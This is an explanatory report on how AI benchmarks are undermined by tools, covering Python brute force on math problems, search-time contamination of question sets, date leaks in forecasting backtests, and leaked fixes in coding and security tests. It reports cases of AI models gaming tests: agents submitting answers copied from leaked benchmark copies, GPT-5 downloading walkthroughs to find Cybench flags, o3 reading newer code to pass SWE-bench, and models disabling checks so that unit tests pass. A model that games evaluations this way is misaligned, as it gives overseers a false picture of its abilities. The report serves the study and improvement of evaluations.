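However, the brute-force check is limited by the ability of the models that carried it out. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were weak even by the standards of early 2025, and a stronger programmer may find efficient searches that they missed. Anyone who keeps using such a benchmark has to repeat the check with each new generation of models and remove or enlarge the problems that fail it.

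Constructing an object also completes only part of a proof. One problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of "uphill paths" on an *n* × *n* board filled with the numbers from 1 to *n*². Another benchmark, Omni-MATH, accepts the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1, which a solver might guess from small boards. MathConstruct asks for a 4 × 4 board with exactly 25 paths. Such a board is harder to guess, but it does not show that a board with 24 paths is impossible.

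### Asking for proofs

Examiners can test the whole argument by requiring a proof. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for example, has six problems that require full proofs, worth seven points each. For *MathArena*, two experts independently marked anonymised solutions to the 2025 problems, using a scheme modelled on the contest's own. The best models scored below 25%, while the leading models that spring averaged about 87% on contests with numerical answers. USAMO problems are also harder, so the proof requirement does not explain the whole gap.

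Requiring a proof does not rule out computation. Checking all 387 million triples in the AIME problem proves the total, provided that the program is correct. Mathematicians have accepted proofs with large computer-checked parts since the four-colour theorem was proved in 1976. But a script that checks every case cannot settle a question about infinitely many cases, and most olympiad problems are of this kind.

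Proof questions also bring difficulties. When *MathArena*'s team tested Grok 4 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, many of its responses gave a final answer without justification. The team had each model write 32 solutions and choose its own best one, which filtered out some of the bare answers. xAI then supplied a short prompt from Grok 4's training that drew out longer solutions, and the score rose from about 12% to 21%. Both scores were low, and no Grok 4 solution earned more than three points out of seven. But the redesigned test had understated what Grok 4 could do because the model often left out its working.

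Marking can also distort scores. xAI reported 62% on the USAMO for Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several copies of the model in parallel, but the company marked the solutions itself. Epoch AI would prefer outside graders who use a common marking scheme and do not know which model wrote each solution, a standard it said no company met at the time.

Requiring proofs doesn't remove every shortcut either. On one of the hardest USAMO problems, Grok 4 Heavy made progress by using Gabriel graphs, a known way of joining points in the plane. Epoch AI thought that probably no contestant had heard of them, and credited the progress less to invention than to background knowledge, which the model would have had even without Python.

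### What happens to the reasoning

A model with Python may get more answers right but explain them less well. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) looked for this effect on PyMath, their collection of 1,679 competition problems. They used a language model to select problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. Only 13 of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 qualified.

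One of their examples asks for the minimum of

*a*/(*b*³ + 4) + *b*/(*c*³ + 4) + *c*/(*d*³ + 4) + *d*/(*a*³ + 4),

where the four numbers are not negative and add up to 4. A model with Python tried some simple patterns and random samples, found nothing below 2/3 and gave that as the minimum. The answer is right: *a* = *b* = 2 and *c* = *d* = 0 gives 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. But failing to find a smaller value does not prove that there isn't one. The researchers call this "tool-induced myopia", meaning that the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. They don't object to a model that uses code for an exact calculation and still supplies the argument.

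They ran seven models on 1,000 of the problems, with and without Python. For the problems a model answered correctly, GPT-5 judged which solution had deeper reasoning and fewer errors.

| Model | Correct without Python (%) | Correct with Python (%) | Comparisons won by the solution with Python (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
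| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 |

On average, Python raised accuracy from 37.6% to 43.3%, but the solutions written with it won only 47.6% of the comparisons. They also left out slightly more of the steps in the reference solutions, 48.8% against 45.9%. A separate model trained to spot faulty steps scored them lower, 71.1 against 76.7.

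Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that reasoning consistently deteriorates with tools, but the results for individual models are more mixed. Accuracy rose most for o4-mini (19.3 points) and Claude Opus 4 (12.5 points), the only two models whose solutions with Python won more of the judge's comparisons than they lost. GPT-4.1-mini lost the most comparisons, and its accuracy fell slightly. So the judge's verdicts do not suggest that gains in accuracy came with worse reasoning. But the step-checking model scored both o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 lower when they used Python, with Claude's score falling from 77.9 to 57.8, so the measures disagree about the models that gained most.

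The measures have weaknesses too. The judge was one of the seven models under test. Counting missing steps against a reference solution penalises valid proofs that take another route, as the researchers acknowledge. They also found that reasoning became less coherent as models made more Python calls, but harder problems may cause both. The most direct evidence comes from the researchers' own reading of solutions that the measures had flagged as high-risk. They found the myopia in about 55% of them.

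They also tried changing how the model uses Python, while keeping the test and the tool the same. Instructing the model to treat Python as an aid to reasoning improved its solutions, as did further training on pairs of better and worse answers. The training also left accuracy 0.6 points higher than with Python alone and 3 points higher than without it. This suggests that some of the damage comes from how models have learned to use Python, so an evaluator who bans it because of poor explanations may be removing a useful aid when better training could improve the explanations.

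## Web search on published question sets

A model with Python still has to turn a problem into a program, but one with web search may be able to skip that step, because many benchmark questions appear online next to their answers. Researchers publish most benchmarks in full so that others can run them and check the results, and search engines index what they publish.

### How a model finds a test's answers

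Suppose a team uploads its questions and answers to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. The team may require people to register before downloading the file, and may add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that AI developers can look for when they remove tests from their training data. Someone then posts a copy that anyone can open, and a search engine indexes it. Later, an evaluator gives one of the questions to a model that can search the web. The model searches for part of the question, opens the closest match, finds the correct answer below the question and submits it for full marks.

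Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They work at Scale AI, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred fields. In one of their logs, an AI agent worked out a wrong answer to an HLE question, then found a different answer in an open copy of the test and submitted that instead. HLE's creators required registration to access the questions, but other people reposted them without that requirement, and some also removed the canary string.

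The researchers define a page as contaminating a test only if its clues come from the test itself. An encyclopedia article that happens to contain the answer doesn't count.

### How much the leaks were worth

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues tested three agents from the search company Perplexity: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They chose Perplexity because its settings let a tester block particular sites, limit searches to chosen sites or exclude pages published after a given date. Each agent answered all of HLE, the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, and GPQA four times over. The prompts were the same as those for models without search.

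The researchers recorded the address of every page an agent retrieved. A short program flagged a question if any of these addresses contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. It flagged about 3.4% of HLE questions for each agent, about 1% of SimpleQA questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% of GPQA questions.

On HLE, Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research scored 20 points higher. The flagged questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%.

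That drop applies only to the flagged questions. If the 15% means percentage points, leaks from Hugging Face added about 0.034 × 15 = 0.5 points to an agent's total on HLE. Half a point can change a leaderboard, because in August 2025 the two leading models that outsiders could test without search, Grok 4 and GPT-5, were 0.1 points apart on HLE.

The program could undercount because it missed copies on blogs and forums, and it could overcount because an address alone does not prove that the agent saw the answer to its question. The rates also depend on the search tool. Agents built on Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

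The researchers then varied what the agents could search:

- With search switched off, Sonar Deep Research's score fell to about a third of its normal level on HLE and to less than half on SimpleQA.
- With only Hugging Face blocked, scores on both tests fell modestly.
- With only Hugging Face allowed, scores were well below those with access to older pages from the whole web.
- With pages limited to those published before the benchmark's release, scores fell somewhat, but stayed well above those without search.

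GPQA scores hardly moved in any of these settings, which suits a test whose writers called it "Google-proof".

Han and colleagues infer from the date limit that pages published after a benchmark's release, such as copies and commentary, help the agents. Some of those pages may be legitimate new sources, however, and Perplexity's filter can miss pages that carry no date. (Date limits matter even more for forecasting questions, where a page written after the event can give away the outcome.)

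Copies of HLE on Hugging Face account for only a small part of the gain in scores from search. Whether the rest is a shortcut depends on what HLE is for. If it is meant to measure what a model knows and how well it reasons, looking up a fact is a shortcut even on a page unrelated to the test. Evaluators can then switch search off or report scores with and without it. Han and colleagues argue that HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA were never meant to measure search, and that search agents need tests written for them.

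### Which leaks raise scores

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what agents retrieve. They used medical questions, which people repost widely on flashcard sites, exam forums and question banks. Most of their results come from Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and reasoning they could read in full.

The paper distinguishes three kinds of contamination. In benchmark metadata leakage, the search results include an address that suggests a test, such as a dataset page or a quiz site, whether or not the agent opens it. In question-context leakage, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or source passage but not the answer. In explicit answer leakage, the page contains both the question and the correct answer. A program detected suspicious addresses and matching text, and a language model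 judged whether the page revealed the answer. On a sample that people also checked, the judge caught 83% of the explicit leaks and raised no false alarms.

The results for explicit answer leakage varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Agent retrieved the answer (%) | Correct without search (%) | Correct with search (%) | Correct when the agent retrieved the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
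| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 97.1 |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.6 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 | 94.9 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9 | 28.5 | 40.6 | 73.9 |
| HLE (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 100 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 88.9 |

Search reliably helped the agent only when a web page explicitly gave the answer. Suspicious web addresses were associated with higher accuracy on four benchmarks and lower accuracy on two, and seeing the question without its answer had no consistent effect. Even an explicit answer sometimes misled the agent for a turn or two because the page listed the options in a different order.

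Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from the HLE questions, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the 77 questions with no suspicious web address. But the agent retrieved explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may reflect differences between the questions. The same comparison on MedQA would imply that contamination lowered the score, since the agent did better on the questions with no suspicious web address.

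MedMCQA gives better evidence, because the agent retrieved answers to 507 questions. It got 84.4% right on other questions, where it saw suspicious web addresses but opened neither the question nor the answer. If it would have done equally well on the 507 without the leaked answers, they account for about 2.5 of the 15 points that search added to its total. This estimate is rough because the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty.

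A high leakage rate does not always inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. It missed so few questions without search that leaked answers could add little to its score.

### What a blocklist catches and what it removes

A blocklist is a list of sites that a model may not open. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the blocklist the company used for HLE. The software blocks any web address that contains one of the list's 27 patterns. Some patterns are narrow, such as the address of a single post on X or of the paper that introduced HLE. Others block whole sites, including Hugging Face, Scale AI's website, the study sites Course Hero and Studocu, and Qiita, where Japanese programmers share notes.

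Blocking Hugging Face prevents a model with a question about machine learning from reading the documentation that developers post there, even if the page has nothing to do with HLE. Simple matching also blocks some sites by accident. For example, the pattern "hf.co", a short address for Hugging Face, matches any address that contains "hf.com".

Anthropic did not measure how much useful research its blocklist prevented. An evaluator could estimate this by running a model with and without the list on similar unpublished questions. These would have no leaked answers to block, so any consistent drop in the model's score with the list on would come from losing legitimate sources.

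A blocklist also blocks only leaks that someone has already found. Anthropic therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every HLE transcript and flag those in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to have found an answer on a page about the test. People reviewed the flagged transcripts and marked the answers in confirmed cases as wrong. A better version of this check later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

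Blocking matters more on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI wrote to test web browsing. OpenAI worked backwards from obscure facts to questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Switching search off would remove the skill BrowseComp measures, so an evaluator can only block parts of the web. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 at least once recognised BrowseComp and obtained its answers.

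An improved check flagged 11 questions in a set-up where one copy of the model directs several others. Anthropic added the leaks to its blocklist and reran those questions. The model still solved eight of them, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score to 85.94%. When the model worked alone, the check flagged three more questions. Anthropic applied the stricter rule there and marked all three wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

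Running the questions again is fairer, because a model that finds a leaked answer might have solved the question anyway. But rerunning them gives the model a second attempt, and the evaluator has to check the new transcripts for leaks too.

Other agents gained more from leaks on BrowseComp. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined five agents and found that 2.1% to 11.2% of their runs tried to reach material from the benchmark. The researchers then blocked Hugging Face's dataset pages, GitHub repositories and any address or search that named a benchmark, and restricted the agents' access to local files. Overall scores fell by 0.1 to 5.1 points.

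Agents-A1 had the largest drop, from 63.4% to 58.3%. On the runs with leaks, its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 46.5%, so it could still solve nearly half of those questions without the leaked material. Pang and colleagues had also built an agent, Glasseeker-9B, which scored 61.6%. The restrictions therefore moved Agents-A1 from above Glasseeker-9B to below it, a reversal like the one in the simple model above. But the researchers had an interest in the comparison, and they gave no leakage rate for their own agent.

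Blocking GitHub does little harm to BrowseComp, but in a programming test it could remove material that programmers normally use. An evaluator therefore needs a different blocklist for each test, and has to update it as people post new copies of the questions.

The stricter alternative is an allowlist, which names the only sites a model may open. It can also fail if the test's questions come from those sites. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. They found no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, they found leaks on 65 of 100 questions according to their appendix, or 78% according to their main text.

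### Questions about the last 90 days

Blocking websites can't stop a model from answering from memory. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions correctly with no web access. It could do this without having seen the questions in training. A model that knows a lot may guess an answer that fits some of the clues and use search only to confirm it, which is much easier than finding an obscure fact from scratch.

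*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests this explanation using BrowseComp questions and a fixed library of documents. The researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer and let the models search the rest. With four attempts at each question, six models solved an average of 26.1% without search, but only 6.2% when they could search the remaining documents.

The search results seem to have drawn the models away from answers they already knew. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, because the researchers explicitly told the models without search to make their best guess. But the models also seem to have relied on memory, since the logs show that more than half of their searches used information that first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document.

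The researchers then redesigned the test by writing new questions about facts too recent for the models to have learned. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that each depend on something published in the 90 days before the researchers built the benchmark. They took events from six regularly updated databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. They discarded famous events, which a model might learn about quickly, and facts that might change, such as a film's total earnings.

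Human writers turned the remaining events into multi-step puzzles. One puzzle asks for the title of a short film released in March 2026, giving clues about its two production companies, its theme and its star, who also directed it. Other people then checked that each question had one correct answer. They also looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and discarded the question if they could replace them all. Three more people tried to solve each question, and the researchers dropped it if anyone succeeded within half an hour.

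On LiveBrowseComp, every model scored below 2% without search. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's abstract reports a drop of 25–40 points, but its results table shows drops of about 14 to 36 points.

The models' ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp, 68.0% to 51.4%, but DeepSeek v3.2 led on the new test, 37.6% to 33.9%. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. This fits the idea that memory had helped some models more than others.

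Lower scores could also mean that the new questions are harder. To check, the researchers gave questions from both tests to people who had not helped write them and who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that neither test is much harder for people, but weaker evidence about the models, which all used the same search service. If that service indexes obscure new pages poorly, the models would lose points for reasons unrelated to how well they search.

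Recent questions lose their advantage over time. The 90-day window ends on the date the researchers built the test, so models trained later on newer text may know the answer to a question about March 2026 without searching. The researchers also posted the dataset on Hugging Face, where an agent may be able to find it long before developers train those models. Using recent facts does not prevent search-time contamination once the questions are public, so evaluators still need a blocklist.

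Memorisation of published tests is already a problem. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, studied 20 benchmarks and base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Some of these models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked examples, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

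The designers of a test like *LiveBrowseComp* therefore have to keep replacing its questions, and each one is expensive because people write it and it goes through several rounds of checking. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this work. One AI agent searches the web for recent facts and drafts a question, another removes unreliable or overly familiar facts, and a third looks for redundant clues and shortcuts. The agents produced 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without them, so memory still helped more than it did on *LiveBrowseComp*.

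Automation also let some faulty questions through. People checked a sample of 400 questions from *EvoBrowseComp* and found that 12.2% had an error in the supporting facts, an ambiguity or a mismatch between the question and its evidence. Such faults may hardly affect a comparison between models that score 30% and 45%, but they matter more as scores approach 90%.

Replacing the questions also makes it difficult to measure progress. If one model scores 40% on the spring questions and a newer one scores 50% on the autumn questions, the newer model may be better or the autumn questions may be easier. Exams for people address this by repeating some questions as an anchor, but in an AI benchmark the repeated questions are the most likely to have leaked. Evaluators can keep some questions private for comparing models, or run the older model on the new set while its developer still offers it.

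## Web search on forecasting questions

A model can't look up the answer to a forecasting question before the event happens. But researchers often test forecasting on past events, because waiting for new ones can take months or years. In this method, called backtesting, they choose a past date, ask the model to forecast as if it were that day, and compare its forecasts with what happened. For example, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) asks models to predict, as of 1 July 2026, whether Britain's first growth estimate for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first reported for the previous quarter. The official figure came out on 13 August.

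The usual measure is the Brier score. If a model gives an event probability *p*, it scores (*p* − 1)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, and its overall score is the average over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Switching search off would keep out news from after the forecast date, but it would also remove part of the skill being tested. Forecasters have to find out what has happened lately and decide how much it matters, and a model without search knows nothing more recent than its training data. Wang and colleagues compared eight models with prices on Polymarket, a betting site where each price is a kind of crowd forecast. Every model did worse than the market without search, but six of the eight came close to it or slightly beat it when they could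 search. Metaculus cites a live test in which removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse.

Evaluators therefore try to allow search but limit it to pages published before the forecast date. A later page can reveal the outcome, even if it is unrelated to the benchmark.

### How date limits fail

Google, DuckDuckGo and Bing all let users limit results to a given period. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain why these filters can still let in later information. A site may update a page without changing its date, an old article may carry new comments or links to later stories, and the search engine may lack a record of when a page first appeared. One of their searches, limited to January–September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January about Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee didn't announce until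 October.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues measured how often date-filtered searches return information from after the cutoff date. They took 393 settled questions from Metaculus, searched for pages from before each question opened, and had a language model grade every page for later information. About a third of the pages contained some. With Google, at least one page gave a major clue for 71% of the questions, and at least one revealed the answer for 41%. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The model's grades matched human grades on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the disagreements were small.

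Some of these leaks would be hard to catch. One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. For a question opened in 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025, and the absence of a war in it revealed the answer.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave gpt-oss-120b web pages for 93 questions from 2025. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages (0.244). With only pages that held major clues or answers, its score improved to 0.108. An ordinary date-limited search would probably help less, because the researchers chose questions with known leaks and removed the clean pages. Still, someone who saw only the improvement could easily have mistaken it for research skill.

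Leaks were more common for older questions. Later information appeared in 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 27% for those from 2025, presumably because sites had had less time to update the newer pages. Using recent questions reduces leaks but does not come close to eliminating them.

Even if every page has the right date, the search engine ranks pages using what its developers and users have learned since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, they got results about American politics, including an explanation of how the Electoral College works. Few people connected that date with politics until a crowd stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021. A date-limited search for "June 18" produced ordinary results about the day. A model could therefore learn from the ranking of old pages which dates, people or places were about to matter.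 Paleka and colleagues can only infer this leak, since they cannot rerun the search engine of 2019.

### Questions that reveal their own answers

A backtest can leak an answer even if the model doesn't search. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because the traveller could not yet know that it was no. Similarly, suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher could use this question in a 2025 backtest, because the Queen's death in 2022 had settled it. But a yes could not have been known until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can rule it out.

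The researchers found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. A third dataset had a different problem because its creators wrote the questions from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One question, set in early November 2024, is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have asked in advance. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are overly specific in this way, though they call this judgement subjective.

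They also trained a small language model from 2021 on this dataset's questions and gave it no news. It got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would get 50%. On questions from Metaculus, the same method reached only 55%.

Restricting search can't fix this because the clue is in the question, so the test's designers have to change which questions they ask. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a past question only if every possible answer could be known by the time of the test. That rules out asking whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, because a backtest run before then could include the question only if the answer were already yes.

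### Asking only about the future

The more thorough redesign is to ask about events that have not happened yet. Models can then search the whole web, because no page contains the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with ForecastBench, and Metaculus does it with FutureEval. (ForecastBench's baseline models get no news, while Metaculus's do.)

Metaculus' *FutureEval* includes tournaments for forecasting bots, which developers build from AI models and search tools. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots. It picked these bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones could not affect the choice. It also hid the professionals'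 forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the team of professionals led the team of bots by only 0.26 points per question in the latest round. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

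Leaked outcomes cannot explain this result, because the bots had to commit to their forecasts before anyone knew the answers. In backtests, which use questions that have already been resolved, outcomes can leak. In 2024 researchers reported that a language model had slightly beaten the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. Another researcher could not reproduce the result on different questions, and Metaculus considers it plausible that wrong dates in Google's results let in later information. In Metaculus's live comparison in the third quarter of that year, professional forecasters beat the best bots by 11.3 points, although professionals are a harder standard than the crowd.

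### What live tests cost

The summer questions ran from May to August, and Wilson published the results on 1 December. A developer who changes a bot in June can't wait that long to find out whether the change helped. Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a two-week tournament, but its questions have to be about events in the very near future. Longer rounds have the same limit to a lesser degree. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that all of Metaculus's tournament questions are short-term, so a tie on them may not extend to forecasts about the next five years. The point is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells the forecasts of its own human experts.

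The samples are also small. The spring gap of 1.25 points had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Narrowing that margin to one point would take about 1,300 shared questions instead of 99, assuming the same spread of scores. Wilson's summer figures imply a margin of roughly six points, so either team could be meaningfully better.

Researchers also can't repeat a live test under the same conditions. Once the events are over, their outcomes are online, and *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) notes that web pages and search results have changed as well. This makes progress hard to measure, as with any test that keeps replacing its questions. The professionals' results offer a rough way to compare rounds, but the professionals use AI too, so they may also be improving.

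Live questions leave one shortcut, copying other people's forecasts. Many of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters can see the market's price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, so a program that repeated the price would have outscored most of them. None beat the price once he allowed for the number of comparisons.

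This complicates the claim in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. A model can match superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, on market questions partly by staying close to the market price. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every forecaster that price and scoring only their improvement on it, so that copying it would score zero.

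### Filters and frozen archives

Some researchers still use past questions but try to keep later information out of the search results. Ma and colleagues combine a date limit with a second language model that removes results containing information from after the cutoff date. They give this model each result and the cutoff date but not the question. After filtering, 1.37% of the results still leaked later information.

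Even this low rate matters because a model could see up to 20 results per question. If leaks fell at random, about 24% of questions with 20 results would have at least one. The real share is probably lower because leaks tend to cluster, and many would not help answer the question.

A filter can also introduce bias by removing good evidence when that evidence is right. The filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) takes both the question and the correct answer as input. Wang and colleagues object that it withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome.

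The alternative is to search a frozen archive, a collection of documents saved before the forecast date. Researchers disagree about whether this is necessary. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes date limits on the search engine Brave as quite reliable, as long as a second filter checks the pages. *FutureSim* (2026) found problems with the dates from search services such as Brave and built an archive of 7.36 million news articles instead. Models can search about 7.12 million of these from the start, and the rest become available over 88 simulated days.

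Later events can affect the search ranking even when models see only saved pages. An earlier system by the company FutureSearch showed models only saved pages but ordered them with a live Google search, so a page that became important later could still rise to the top. FABench, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, avoids this by ranking its archive with word statistics from documents older than the forecast date. The archive holds about 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood before 1 July 2026.

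FABench also offers a live web search in which a language model checks each page's timing without seeing the question. This model withheld 16% of the pages. The two kinds of search can be compared on the same 287 questions. The scale below runs from 50 (always answering 50%) to 100 (perfect forecasts), and each score is an average over the eight models.

| What the model could search | Average score |
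|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.0 |
| Archive only | 55.7 |
| Screened web only | 56.5 |
| Both | 56.4 |

The archive alone provided nearly four fifths of the gain from using both, and none of that can come from pages written later. The screened web added 0.8 points more than the archive, so any remaining leaks could have contributed at most about that much on average, unless the rest of the web search was worse than the archive.

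The archive fell short on technology, health and culture. Questions in these fields are often about whether a company or regulator will do something on schedule, and the best evidence may be on its own website, which a news archive can miss. The archive's benefit was also less consistent in an earlier trial with 232 questions set on 1 March 2026. One DeepSeek model scored 54.1 without search and 52.6 with the archive, although it could make only 20 searches or page requests per question, compared with 100 in the main test.

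Researchers have to renew their archives, because a model trained after the forecast date may already know what happened. FutureSearch warns that even among models trained before that date, newer ones can target their searches better because they know more about the recent news. Wang and colleagues can generate new questions for any past date that their news archive covers, so they don't have to plan each test in advance.

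Even with a good archive, the choice of questions can give away answers. Some of FABench's deadlines were as late as the end of December 2026, but every question in the set had been settled by 17 September. One asked whether GPT-6 would come out by 30 September, which realistically could be settled early only if the answer was yes. A model that suspected a backtest could therefore infer the answer without opening a page.

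## Internet access and repository history in coding and security tests

Coding and security tests share a weakness with backtests because they also draw on the past. Their designers use bugs that programmers have already fixed and hacking contests that have ended, so the solutions are usually public. A model needs a terminal to do the work, and often an internet connection to install software, but it can also use them to fetch the solution.

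### Fixed bugs and finished contests

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair software, using bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model gets the text of a report and a copy of the project from before the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that repairs are scored with unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. One set of tests fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Another set checks that the repair has not broken anything else. The model has access to neither set. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

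One problem comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its login code queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The fix added two lines that stop the function early if the username or password is missing. Anyone can read those lines on GitHub or in a later release of Django.

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. Competitors break into a vulnerable system or examine its files to find a secret string, called a flag. Organisers or competitors often post walkthroughs afterwards, and some contain the flag.

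Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that a model can run any command in the simplest harnesses. The command that downloads a missing file can also download a walkthrough, so an evaluator can't block access to walkthroughs by removing a separate search tool.

### CAISI's search of its own logs

In December 2025 CAISI, the US government's evaluators, reported how often models had cheated in its past tests. There were too many transcripts for people to read, so AI models read them first, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Each reviewer model received a transcript, its score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. It rated its confidence in each finding from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted findings with an average rating of at least 5 across the reviewers. People then checked every case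 in which cheating had succeeded.

CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 solving a Cybench challenge with a flag or walkthrough from the web, one case of o3 doing so, and none for nine other models. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs, searched them for "HTB", which matched the flag's format, and submitted the result.

Five models had also attempted 498 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks once each. o3 passed two of them after reading a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix, and no other model did this. CAISI had allowed internet access so that models could install the packages a task required, but o3 could use the same installer to download the latest release of the faulty library and read the fix.

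The shares below, from Hamin and Edelman, are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed some cases.

| Benchmark | How the model passed | Share of logs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found a flag or walkthrough online | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to satisfy the unit tests | 0.2 |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended weakness | 4.8 |

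The last and largest figure comes from a faulty grader. CVE-Bench asks a model to attack a server by exploiting a particular known vulnerability, or CVE. The grader checked only for an effect, such as the server becoming unresponsive. On one task, GPT-4o made the server unresponsive by sending it endless random data.

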